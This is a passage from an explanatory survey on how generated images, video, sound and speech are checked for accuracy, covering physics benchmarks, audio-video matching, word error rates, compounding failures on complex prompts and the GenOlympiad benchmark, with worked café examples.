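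The test results don't establish how much search helps. Nano Banana 2 had web and image search switched on when it came first in KnowVis, but Yu and colleagues don't compare it with the same model without search. In GenOlympiad, GPT-6 Astra had internet access and beat the image generators on world knowledge, but it drew its pictures by writing code, which could explain some of the difference. A direct test would give one generator the same prompts with search on and off, then change a fact on a page the generator retrieves to see whether the picture changes too.

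### Checking an infographic against its table

When the user supplies the data, a checker can compare every part of the picture with those data. Suppose the café owner uploads a table of last month's sales of six soups and asks for a bar chart. The columns on the right describe an invented but realistic result.

| Soup | Bowls sold (owner's table) | Number printed on the chart | Bar length in pixels | Pixels per bowl sold |
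|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leek | 120 | 120 | 600 | 5.0 |
| Tomato | 90 | 90 | 450 | 5.0 |
| Lentil | 75 | 57 | 375 | 5.0 |
| Mushroom | 60 | 60 | 360 | 6.0 |
| Pumpkin | 45 | 30 | 150 | 3.3 |
| Pea | 30 | 45 | 225 | 7.5 |

The checker starts with the labels, which include all six soups, spelled correctly. The printed numbers are wrong for lentil, pumpkin and pea. The checker then measures each bar from the zero line and divides its length by the sales figure in the table, which should give the same result in every row. Three bars give 5 pixels per bowl. At that scale, the mushroom bar should be 300 pixels long, but it is 20 per cent too long. The pumpkin and pea bars are also wrong.

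That makes 12 correct items out of 18. The model drew the pumpkin and pea bars correctly, with the correct numbers, but swapped their names. Swapping them back would fix four of the six errors. The lentil row has the right bar but the wrong number, so readers will disagree about how much lentil soup the café sold, depending on which of the two they trust.

A quicker check that only looks for each name and number somewhere on the chart would find 11 of the 12 and report the 75 as missing. It would not detect the swap or the long mushroom bar. GenExam's relaxed formula would give the chart 67 per cent, assuming equal weight on the 18 items, full marks for spelling and readability, and none for logical consistency. GenExam's strict score would be 0.

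The owner supplied every figure, so all six errors are failures to draw facts the model had been given. Suppose the chart also has a headline, "Soup sales up 20 per cent". The table covers only one month, so it can't support any statement about growth, but a checker who goes through the table row by row won't check the headline. To catch an invention like this, the checker also has to look for each of the picture's claims in the table, as with generated text.

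## Physics, timing and speech in generated video and audio

A still picture of a spoon falling off a café counter only has to look right for an instant. A video of the fall also shows what happens next, and anyone who has dropped a spoon can check it. Time adds four requirements:

- Objects have to persist. Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPhy-2*, describe a clip from OpenAI's Sora in which the number of oranges in a juggler's pattern changes.
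- Causes have to come before their effects. In a clip from another generator, Cosmos, a javelin throws up sand before it reaches the ground.
- Sounds have to match events. The spoon should clink when it lands on the tiles, and only then.
- Speech has to contain the words of the script, in order and without additions.

### Laws of motion or familiar cases

A model could generate a falling spoon correctly because it has learned how things fall, or because it has seen many similar falls. Kang, Yue and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024). They wrote a simulator in which simple shapes move in two dimensions under laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy, then trained diffusion models on the simulated videos to predict the shapes' motion from the first few frames.

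The models predicted perfectly when the test cases fell within the range of the training data. They improved on new combinations of familiar elements as Kang and colleagues increased the data and model size, but they failed outside the training range. For example, if all the balls in training move at 1 to 4 metres per second and a test ball starts at 6, a model that had learned inertia would keep it at 6, while one that imitates the nearest case might slow it towards 4.

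Kang and colleagues call the second behaviour "case-based". They found that colour had the most influence on which case a model imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares might therefore turn a blue ball into a blue square.

The researchers conclude that making models larger isn't enough for the models to discover physical laws. The evidence is strong for the simulator, where the researchers controlled everything the models saw. It is weaker for commercial generators, which train on far more varied video, so fewer requests fall outside what their training covered. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on those generators without knowing what is in their training data.

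### Comparing generated videos with filmed experiments

Another approach is to film something unusual and have the model predict how it continues. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced one such test, Physics-IQ, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*. They ran 66 experiments, including a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives up to the first three seconds of a video, or just the last frame of that opening, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also receive a description that doesn't reveal the outcome.

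Software finds the pixels where something moves in the real and generated videos. If M_real and M_gen are these two sets of pixels, the first measure is

$$\text{Spatial IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}.$$

If 1,000 pixels show movement in each video and 600 of those pixels are the same in both, the first measure is 600/1,400, or 0.43. A second measure makes the same comparison frame by frame, so dominoes that fall in the right place but a second late score well on the first measure and badly on the second. A third also includes how much movement occurs at each place, and a fourth compares the pixels' colours. Two real takes of the same experiment average 0.678 on the first measure, so the combined score is scaled so that a second real take scores 100.

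Google's VideoPoet scored 29.5, the highest of the eight model versions tested. Some of the shortfall came from the test itself. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 reference videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck without indicating the ball's speed. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and changed the scoring formula so that every video counts equally.

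| Model | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The formulas differ, so changes in rank matter more than changes in score. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. With the original formula and reference videos, better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, mostly because it moved the camera less. Camera movement makes a pixel comparison unreliable even if every object behaves correctly.

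Sora 2's score also fell over time, from 42.8 in a single run with the original prompts in October 2025 to 13.5 in December and an average of 12.7 in April 2026. A change to OpenAI's service could explain the drop, though this can't be confirmed from the scores alone. A score for a model that runs on its developer's servers may therefore apply only to the date of the test.

Models have improved somewhat since VideoPoet. Rädsch and colleagues cite a top score of 62.6 on the original test. On the verified test, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports scores of 29.2 to 43.6 for image-to-video models trained with its method for improving physical prediction.

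### Ratings, questions and measurements

Physics-IQ can mark down a video for showing a different but equally possible outcome, such as a domino that topples to the other side, while human raters can accept either outcome. Bansal and colleagues used seven video generators to make videos from prompts about 197 actions, most of them sports. Three people rated how well each video matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. In a separate task, raters judged the physics without seeing the prompt. A video passed if its average rating, rounded to a whole number, was at least 4 on both scales.

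The best model, Wan2.1-14B, passed 32.6 per cent of the time, and 21.9 per cent of the time on a harder subset of 60 actions. CogVideoX-5B scored 0 on that subset because Bansal and colleagues had chosen actions on which it always failed. The videos broke about 40 per cent of the rules about conservation of mass or momentum, but less than 20 per cent of those about reflection or buoyancy.

The combined pass rate can hide which requirement a model fails. *Phantom* (2026) reports that a small Wan 2.2 model scored 69.2 for physics on VideoPhy-2 but only 24.5 for matching the prompt, so many of its videos showed believable physics but not the scene requested. The same model scored 25.2 for physics and 41.5 for matching the prompt on the earlier VideoPhy test, so a physics score is evidently hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

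The newest tests are designed to locate errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) has 40 tasks in areas such as mechanics, optics, fluids and surface tension. Each task has a starting image and preset physical criteria. Software measures whether the generated video meets the criteria and needs no reference video. Eight models produced 1,280 videos, and the best model scored 57.76 out of 100. The software was checked on synthetic videos with known physics, but it may be less accurate on generated videos, where objects can blur or change shape.

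*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 8,920 yes-or-no questions about 1,115 scenes, with the answers balanced as POPE does for still images. But the judge sees only a sample of frames. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) also found that current models write such questions much as people do but are worse at answering them. Brief errors are a particular problem. *PhyProbe* (2026) reports that its automatic scorer is less sensitive to objects that suddenly appear or vanish, which are among the clearest failures of persistence.

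### When realism and physics come apart

In one Physics-IQ experiment, a burning match goes into a glass of water. Every frame of Runway Gen 3's continuation looked realistic, but a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire from the match.

To compare realism with physics more generally, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 77.3 per cent for VideoPoet. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0, and VideoPoet the highest. Realism and physics were not significantly correlated across the eight model versions.

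Eight data points are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and Sora lost marks for cutting between camera angles, which breaks the instructions but not the laws of physics. VideoPhy-2 offers better evidence because it compares individual videos. Its physics ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with an automatic score for aesthetics and 0.002 with one for motion quality. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a video can be beautiful without looking realistic. But both studies are evidence against using a video's appearance to judge its physics.

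The two can still improve together. *Physics Question Scene Graph* ranked two commercial models, Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, above the open Wan 2.1 for physical realism.

### Are video models models of the world?

Some researchers call video generators "world models", or programs that simulate how the world behaves. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that video generation offers a direct route to such a model because people learn about their surroundings mainly through vision. Supporters also argue that prediction forces a model to learn physics. For example, a model needs to learn something about how liquids mix to predict the next frame of a video in which someone pours juice into water. Language models learned grammar by predicting text, so video models might learn gravity in a similar way.

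Sceptics reply that a model trained only on videos can't intervene in the events they show. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns what the push caused, but the model learns only that some events tend to follow others. It may also succeed by copying common patterns. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model inferred the motion or followed a prompt that said the apple falls.

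The dispute depends partly on what a model does when the scene changes and the text doesn't reveal the outcome. Physics-IQ includes scenes in which a kettlebell and a sheet of paper are each dropped on a pillow. If a generated pillow sinks equally under both, the model isn't using the objects' weight. A pillow that sinks only under the kettlebell is better evidence that it is, but the model could have learned that from similar videos. Kang and colleagues' results support the sceptics on unfamiliar cases, while Motamed and colleagues regard the question as open and expect prediction alone to bring large improvements.

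Imitating ordinary falls may be good enough for an advertisement in which a spoon falls off a counter. It is much riskier for planning a robot's movements, because the robot may encounter a combination of objects and forces that the training videos didn't include.

### Sound that agrees with the picture

If a generator produces sound with its video, the sound has to match the picture in meaning, timing and location. When a metal spoon lands on tile at the left of the picture, the sound has to be a clink, occur as the spoon lands and, in stereo, come mostly from the left.

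Automatic tests of whether a prompt, video and soundtrack match in meaning usually turn each into a vector and compare the vectors in pairs. The video and the soundtrack can each be very similar to the prompt without matching each other. For the prompt "a man and a woman talking in a café", a video in which only the man's lips move and a recording of only the woman's voice both fit the prompt, but they don't fit each other.

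Video and audio can each match the text without matching each other. If the text's vector has a positive cosine similarity of c with both the video's and the audio's vectors, the similarity between video and audio could be as low as 2c² − 1. For c = 0.7, that is −0.02, or effectively no similarity. This lower bound holds only if all three vectors come from the same model.

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures all three pairs, using a different model for each, and estimates the timing error between sound and picture. It tests 15 systems on 500 detailed prompts, 100 of which describe real YouTube clips. The table shows some of the results; higher is better except in the last column.

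| System | Text–video | Text–audio | Audio–video | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.244 | 0.234 | 0.286 | 0.68 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.288 | 0.87 |
| PixVerse V5.5 | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.182 | 0.66 |
| Wan 2.2 + MMAudio | 0.246 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.89 |
| AudioLDM2 + MTV | 0.239 | 0.270 | 0.164 | 1.16 |

The last two rows are pipelines that use separate models for video and sound. In one, Wan 2.2 makes a silent video and MMAudio adds the sound. In the other, AudioLDM2 makes the sound first and MTV then makes the video. Wan 2.2 with MMAudio scored slightly higher than Veo 3.1 on both comparisons with the text, but its sound matched its pictures less well. AudioLDM2 with MTV had the highest text–audio similarity of all 15 systems but one of the lowest audio–video similarities. PixVerse had the smallest timing error, but its sounds were often a poor match for what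 was on screen.

All 15 systems scored between 0.232 and 0.247 in the text–video column, but their scores on a checklist of the prompts' visual instructions ranged from 33 to 79. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked that checklist and also rated realism. Veo 3.1 had the best overall average, 70.3, with 87 for video realism but only 50 for audio realism. The systems made more errors on instructions for sound effects than on those for speech or music. The audio realism ratings are the least certain, because Gemini differed most from human raters on them. Some of the researchers work for the developer of Kling, whose model came third.

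Timing needs a separate measure. One common score for sound and picture, which *JavisDiT++* (2026) describes, compares each frame with the whole soundtrack and averages the results, so playing the frames in reverse order would not change it. The timing measure in T2AV-Compass might detect the reversal, but none of T2AV-Compass's measures of agreement between sound and picture covers the direction a sound comes from. Cao and colleagues mention another test, VABench, that includes stereo sound.

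Newer tests are more detailed. *AVGen-Bench* (2026) also measures whether speech is intelligible, music has the right pitch and faces stay consistent. It has 235 prompts, according to *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal* (2026), which uses it alongside T2AV-Compass. *CAST-Bench* (November 2026) traces each sound to its source and scores single-shot videos separately from those with several shots. Cuts make the tracing harder, since a kettle may keep whistling after it has left the picture. Developers can also use timing scores to choose examples for preference training, as in *SyncDPO* (2026).

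### Skipped, repeated and invented words

Speech synthesis has an unusually clear specification because the user supplies the exact words. But many current systems generate speech one audio token at a time, as a language model generates text, and can lose track of their position in the script. They may skip a line, repeat a phrase or continue with words that aren't in the script.

Researchers usually check generated speech by transcribing it with a speech recogniser and calculating the word error rate against the script. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the script.

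Suppose the café's recorded message should be "Soup night is on Thursday the twelfth of March at seven and tickets cost six pounds including bread and tea", which is 20 words.

| What the synthetic voice does | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Says "eight" instead of "six" | 1 wrong | 5% |
| Adds "booking is essential" | 3 extra | 15% |
| Skips "and tickets cost six pounds" | 5 missing | 25% |
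| Says "on Thursday the twelfth of March" twice | 6 extra | 30% |
| Repeats "and tea" 15 more times | 30 extra | 150% |

The wrong price has the lowest error rate but may cause the most trouble at the door, whereas the repeated date is only annoying. Because there is no limit to the number of extra words, the word error rate can exceed 100 per cent. A Swahili example in *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) had a character error rate of 634 per cent, with a transcript that repeated "kwa hivyo" ("therefore") over and over.

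Text-to-speech is much less reliable on long scripts than on short ones. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) ran a small Qwen3-TTS model ten times on each script and recorded the worst result. The word error rate was 5.4 per cent for scripts under 500 words and 35.2 per cent for those over 1,500. Most of the gap came from skips of at least ten words and from wrong or invented passages of at least 20 words. Other errors were no more frequent in long scripts. Length seems to matter less within single sentences. The multilingual study found that numbers, names and words borrowed from another language caused more trouble than length did.

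Some researchers look for these failures without a transcript. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) flags a clip if it lasts more than a second per word or is over 50 per cent longer than a real recording of the same text. Two people checked 100 flagged clips and 100 unflagged ones, and found skipped, repeated or invented words in 54 of the flagged clips and three of the unflagged ones. The study reports that the rule catches 94.7 per cent of faulty clips, but this figure depends on checking equal numbers from each group. If the rule flagged 500 clips out of 10,000, the same proportions would imply 270 faulty clips among those and 285 among the other 9,500, so it would miss more than half. The rule is also poorly suited to finding skipped words, because skips make a clip shorter.

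*AlignDPO* (2026) instead matches the audio to the script and reports the share of clips with skipped, repeated or invented words, as well as the word error rate. Human checkers found such errors in 24 of 53 clips from the original model and in 5 after preference training.

### What the word error rate misses

The word error rate includes the recogniser's own mistakes. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), a recogniser checked several synthetic versions of each sentence. Of the sentences for which it rejected every version, 69 to 80 per cent contained a word that it also missed in a human recording. Those results can't show whether the synthetic voice was at fault. The study recommends publishing the recogniser's error rate on human speech for comparison and having people listen to disputed words, though its own listening test hadn't yet taken place. Recognisers such as Whisper also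 invent text. On the difficult recordings in *HALAS* (2026), they did so in 21.4 to 43.8 per cent of clips, depending on the model.

The error rate can penalise a correctly pronounced name and miss a mispronounced one. The English surname Beauchamp is usually pronounced "Beecham". If a synthetic voice says it correctly, a speech recogniser may write "Beecham", which counts as an error. If the voice wrongly says "Bo-shom", the recogniser may write "Beauchamp", which counts as correct.

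Emphasis can change the meaning of a sentence without changing its words. "I didn't order the leek soup" suggests that somebody else did if the stress is on "I", and that the speaker ordered another soup if it is on "leek". A transcript doesn't show which word was stressed. It also doesn't show whether the voice changed from one speaker to another halfway through, so researchers measure speaker identity separately, usually by comparing a vector computed from the synthetic voice with one from a reference recording.

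Automatic scores for other qualities of speech, such as intonation, speaking rate and emotion, also need testing. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) compares such scores with human judgments. Some of its tests use two versions of the same sentence, one with a fault such as a stutter or hum, so that differences in wording can't affect the comparison.

### Music and sound effects

A script specifies a speech much more fully than a written request specifies a piece of music. If the café owner asks for "a cheerful accordion waltz, 30 seconds long, at 120 beats per minute", a listener or a program can check the instrument, metre, length and tempo. Whether it is cheerful depends more on the listener. Many different melodies would fit the request. If she wants a particular tune, she has to supply the notes or a recording, which a checker can then compare with the result. Pitch accuracy, one of the measures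 in *AVGen-Bench*, makes sense only when the request or a reference determines which notes are right.

A sound-effect prompt such as "rain on a tin roof" identifies the source and the material but not how heavy the rain is or whether the listener is indoors. A video settles some of these details, since the sound of heavy rain doesn't suit a picture of drizzle. T2AV-Compass includes a rating for whether a sound fits the visible material, so a wooden spoon that rings like metal should score lower.

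The order of events is easier to check. For the prompt "a door opens, someone walks across the room, then a bell rings", a listener or sound-detection program notes when each sound starts. If only the door and footsteps are swapped, two of the three pairs of sounds are still in the right order. The checker also has to confirm that all three sounds are present, because a clip with only a bell has no pair in the wrong order. A single similarity score for the whole clip doesn't show which sound came first.

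For videos with several shots, *MSAVBench* (2026) uses a judge model to answer yes-or-no questions about whether events happen in the right order and have plausible causes. The judge receives frames taken at regular intervals, so it can miss a brief event between two frames, and still frames don't show when a sound occurs.

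## Why complex prompts fail

Suppose a café owner asks for a poster with ten requirements, such as the date, the ticket price, three bowls of soup and a green border. If an image generator meets each requirement 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it meets all ten on about 60 per cent of posters. With twenty requirements, the figure is about 36 per cent.

In general, if each of N requirements fails with probability ε, the chance of meeting all of them is

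$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this for chains of reasoning steps, and the arithmetic is the same for a list of requirements. When ε is small, the two sides are nearly equal, so the result depends mostly on εN, the average number of errors per poster. If the average is one, about 37 per cent of posters have no errors. For nine posters out of ten to meet all twenty requirements, the generator would have to meet each requirement about 99.5 per cent of the time.

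### Why independence is only an approximation

If a model meets each of ten requirements for a poster 95 per cent of the time, between 50 and 95 per cent of its posters will meet all ten. The share is 95 per cent if the same posters fail every requirement, and 50 per cent if no poster fails more than one.

Multiplying the success rates for each part of a task can underestimate overall success when one success makes the next easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI agents play a wire-cutting game. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they had to make one cut. If the cuts were independent, they would succeed at five cuts 31 per cent of the time. They succeeded 52 per cent of the time, apparently because they could reuse the way of communicating they had worked out for the first cut.

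Multiplying success rates can also overestimate how often a model meets every requirement, because requirements can interfere with one another. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave language models one to ten instructions at once, such as including a keyword or using bullet points, and checked the results with fixed rules. When they predicted how often a model would follow every instruction by multiplying success rates measured one instruction at a time, the predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points for five instructions and 34 for ten. When they instead used success rates measured with all the instructions present, the average errors fell to 4 and 2 points.

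So the multiplication worked well, and the main problem was that instructions became harder to follow when combined with others. In a related test on computer code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99 per cent of the time when this was the only style rule, and 20 per cent of the time when there were five others. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the ones that reasoned before answering did better. But long lists remained hard for somewhat later models. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the best of 20 models reached 68 per cent accuracy when a business report had to include 500 keywords.

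For images, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, propose measuring this interference with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{F_{\text{joint}}}{F_{\text{count}} \times F_{\text{spatial}} \times F_{\text{negation}}},$$

where each F is a success rate. A ratio of 1 means that the requirements are independent, and a lower one means that they interfere. They write that image generators consistently fall below 1. Their worked example, in which three success rates of 70 per cent give a joint rate of 20 per cent instead of 34, is an illustration and not a measurement.

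Results on GenEval, an automatic test of objects, colours, counts and positions, suggest that interference varies a great deal between models. Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) used it to test six open image generators in *Infinity and Beyond*. SDXL, from 2023, drew a single object in the right colour 86.2 per cent of the time. If it drew each object independently, it would get two objects in different colours right about 74 per cent of the time, but its score was only 21.0 per cent. Infinity-8B, from 2025, scored 88.6 per cent on one object and 76.5 per cent on two, close to the predicted 78.5. The comparison is rough because the two categories use different prompts.

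### One success or success every time

Suppose the generator gets the soup poster right 60 per cent of the time, and the owner runs it four times. If p is the success rate of one run and k is the number of runs, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the chances of at least one success and of success every time as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Here they come to 97 and 13 per cent. The 97 per cent matters to an owner who looks at all four posters and picks the best, and the 13 per cent matters to an online shop whose software publishes four pictures unchecked.

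These formulas require each prompt's own success rate, and an average over many prompts can mislead. If a generator always succeeds on 60 per cent of prompts and never on the rest, its average success rate is 60 per cent, but retrying a failed prompt will never succeed.

*Bank-World* (2026) shows how much models can differ in consistency. AI agents attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In one setting, the agents running Grok and Sol looked equally good by their best attempts, since each succeeded at least once on 20 tasks. But Sol succeeded all eight times on eight tasks, while Grok did so on only one.

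### Where the errors come from

In most image generators, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and attention layers combine these with the developing image. The generator and some text encoders, such as CLIP's, learn from captioned pictures, while other encoders learn from text alone. Researchers have blamed the encoder, the attention layers and the captions for errors in complicated images, with varying amounts of evidence. The table shows how often, in per cent, three of the generators Shahabadi and colleagues tested passed GenEval's checks.

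| Requirement | SDXL (2023) | Flux-Schnell (2024) | Infinity-8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Two objects | 66 | 89 | 94 |
| Two objects, each in its own colour | 21 | 51 | 77 |
| The right number of objects | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| The right positions | 11 | 26 | 58 |

The best evidence concerns the text encoder. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators with eight encoder set-ups, and the generators' scores on a test of complicated prompts ranged from 54.7 to 77.4. With one encoder, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging the vectors from all the layers instead of using only the last layer raised the score from 71.2 to 75.5. The encoder itself hadn't changed, so it must already have held some information that the generator hadn't been receiving in a usable form.

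A test without images supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues paired each caption with one true statement and several false ones. When the language model Qwen3-8B answered questions about the captions in words, it was right 97.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared only its vectors, the true statement was the closest match to the caption 53.6 per cent of the time. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the test represents each text with a single vector, while an image generator usually receives one for every token.

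The encoder can't fully explain why complex prompts fail. Infinity-8B and Infinity-2B use the same encoder, but the 8B model put objects in the right positions 58 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the 2B model.

#### Missing objects and misplaced attributes

SDXL almost always drew one object but often left out one of two, so missing knowledge of the objects can't explain most of the omissions. A common explanation involves attention. At position i in the image, the layer gives the prompt's token j the weight

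$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where q and k are vectors computed from the image and the prompt, and d is their length. The weights at each position add up to 1. If "cup" gets most of the weight everywhere, little is left for "plate", and the plate may never appear.

Attention could also attach attributes to the wrong object. One prompt in *FineGRAIN* (2025), a test of image generators' typical failures, describes a miniature red sheep driving a white car. If "red" gets a high weight in the area of the car, the generator may draw a red car with a white sheep, or make both red. *CoBind* (2026) describes the maps of attention weights expected when this happens, but does not present them as a result.

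The encoder or the captions may also explain the white sheep. CLIP's vectors can leave out details that its training didn't require, so they may record "red", "white", "sheep" and "car" but not which colour belongs to which object. White sheep are also far more common in photographs than red ones.

#### Counting and position

Vatsa and colleagues argue that attention is badly suited to counting because it processes the whole picture in parallel and has no step that keeps a tally. They report that errors grow with the requested number raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5, so doubling the number would multiply the error by 2.3 to 2.8. (If the error is a failure rate, this can hold only for small numbers, since a rate can't exceed 100 per cent.)

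The training data could also explain the growth in errors. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that under 2 per cent of training samples contain more than five of an object, so a generator has few examples of larger numbers. The growth therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

They estimate that under 5 per cent of samples involve several spatial relations. Some requests are also ambiguous, because "to the left of the waiter" could mean the viewer's left or the waiter's. And a generator can satisfy each relation separately but not all of them together. It might put the bowl on the table and the spoon beside the bowl, but leave no room for the vase. SDXL drew both objects in 66 per cent of pictures of pairs but got positions right in only 11 per cent of the pictures that tested them, which suggests that placing objects is a separate problem from drawing them.

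#### Negation and common sense

Captions seldom mention what is absent from a picture. Vatsa and colleagues report that explicit negation appears in about 0.4 per cent of captions in the COCO dataset, 0.6 per cent in LAION-400M and 2.5 per cent in CC12M. A generator trained on such captions has mostly seen the word "flowers" with pictures of flowers, so the prompt "a café table with no flowers" may well produce flowers.

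Captions that combine these features are even rarer. If negation, high counts and several spatial relations occurred independently at the rates above, fewer than six in a million LAION-400M captions would contain all three. Adding negated captions to the training data helps, but methods that represent absence directly, such as with an empty box in a layout, generally work better. This suggests that the rarity of training examples is only part of the cause.

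Prompts that contradict common sense also conflict with the training data. One test prompt asks for a novelty compass whose red needle points south, and generators tend to draw an ordinary compass. The best evidence that the training data contribute to such errors comes from Lei and colleagues' tests with altered laws of nature, in which generators did worse even when the prompt described the strange result.

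Vatsa and colleagues conclude that current designs have a fundamental flaw that larger models won't fix. The improvement from SDXL to Infinity-8B counts against the stronger version of this claim. An example from Hu and colleagues does too. They left a prompt with eight objects and eight spatial relations out of their GenOlympiad benchmark because GPT-Image-2 had drawn it correctly. A single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed, but long lists of ordinary objects evidently no longer reliably make the best models fail.

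### GenOlympiad

GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, has 801 prompts that average 199 words. Hu and colleagues aimed for constraints that are hard to satisfy but easy to verify. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131.

The grading starts with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are visible. An image that fails any of these scores 0. An image that passes them all moves on to the hard questions, which average 2.2 per prompt. For the dice, Gemini 2.5 Flash draws a box around each one, checks the boxes and reads the numbers, and a program counts the dice and adds the numbers. Like GenExam, the benchmark has two scores. The strict score is the percentage of graded tasks in which the image passes every hard question. The relaxed score gives partial credit, so a picture with 23 dice that add up to 127 would get marks for the count.

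These are the strict scores of two image generators, of one of them with rewritten prompts, and of GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing code:

| Axis | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | Twelve lines that all end in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Latent computation | The 23 dice | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
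| Counterfactual instructions | The losing football team celebrates | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbolic systems | A molecule drawn from its chemical code | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| Long-range consistency | A comic character keeps the same hat | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Quantity and precision | An exact ratio or angle | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | Water jets from different heights | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
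| Spatial and 3D reasoning | Three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | Flags, or today's air quality | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| All tasks | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Nano Banana Pro had the highest relaxed score of the image generators, at 40.0, followed by GPT-Image-2.5 at 29.6 and Seedream 5.0 Pro at 28.4. Seedream's strict score of 15.1 was slightly higher than GPT-Image-2.5's, so the two are effectively tied. Open-weight models had strict scores between 1.0 and 3.5, while OpenAI's successive image models scored 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9.

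#### Drawing with code and rewriting prompts

A program can place exactly 37 sweets with a loop, which may be why GPT-6 Astra did so much better than the image generators on quantities. Astra's access to web search may also have helped. Its pictures scored lower on an automatic rating of appearance, with 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5 and 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro.

In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them, and the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. Over half the gain came from computation and text tasks, where Sol could work out the numbers on the dice or compose the rhyming lines, and the image model only had to draw them. The gain depended on the rewriter, since another one, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1.

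The strict spatial score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Sol scored 28.2 on the same axis when it drew with code, so it could apparently work out more of the geometry than the image model could draw from a description. The fall is less certain, because it amounts to about five tasks if the axes are of similar size, and the relaxed spatial score hardly changed (34.6 to 34.3). But PromptEnhancer's rewrites also lowered the strict spatial score, to 8.9.

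#### How far to trust the scores

The prompts are difficult by design, so the café owner can't use the scores to estimate how often her poster will fail. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 generate roughly 1,600 task ideas, using prompts on which GPT-Image-2 had failed as examples. They then tried the tasks on five image generators and kept the tasks with low average scores. One rule, for example, kept tasks that averaged below 35 if at least two generators received a score and fewer than three got full marks.

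This selection probably lowers the scores of the five generators, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-Image-2 was one of the five and GPT-Image-2.5 wasn't, so part of the improvement from GPT-Image-2 to GPT-Image-2.5 may come from the choice of tasks. Comparing axes is also risky, because the filter removed easy tasks from every axis. A low physics score may mean that physics is hard to draw, or that the brainstorming produced harder physics tasks.

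The grader leaves a task out of a system's score if it can't locate the relevant objects or read the text. It did this more often for weaker generators, with a rank correlation of −0.92 between the share of tasks left out and the strict score. A generator that passed 60 of 600 graded tasks, with another 200 left out, would score 10 per cent. Counting all 200 as failures would lower its score to 7.5 per cent. The exclusions may therefore inflate weak generators' scores and understate the gaps between weak and strong ones. Some excluded pictures could be correct, though, since one object can legitimately hide another.

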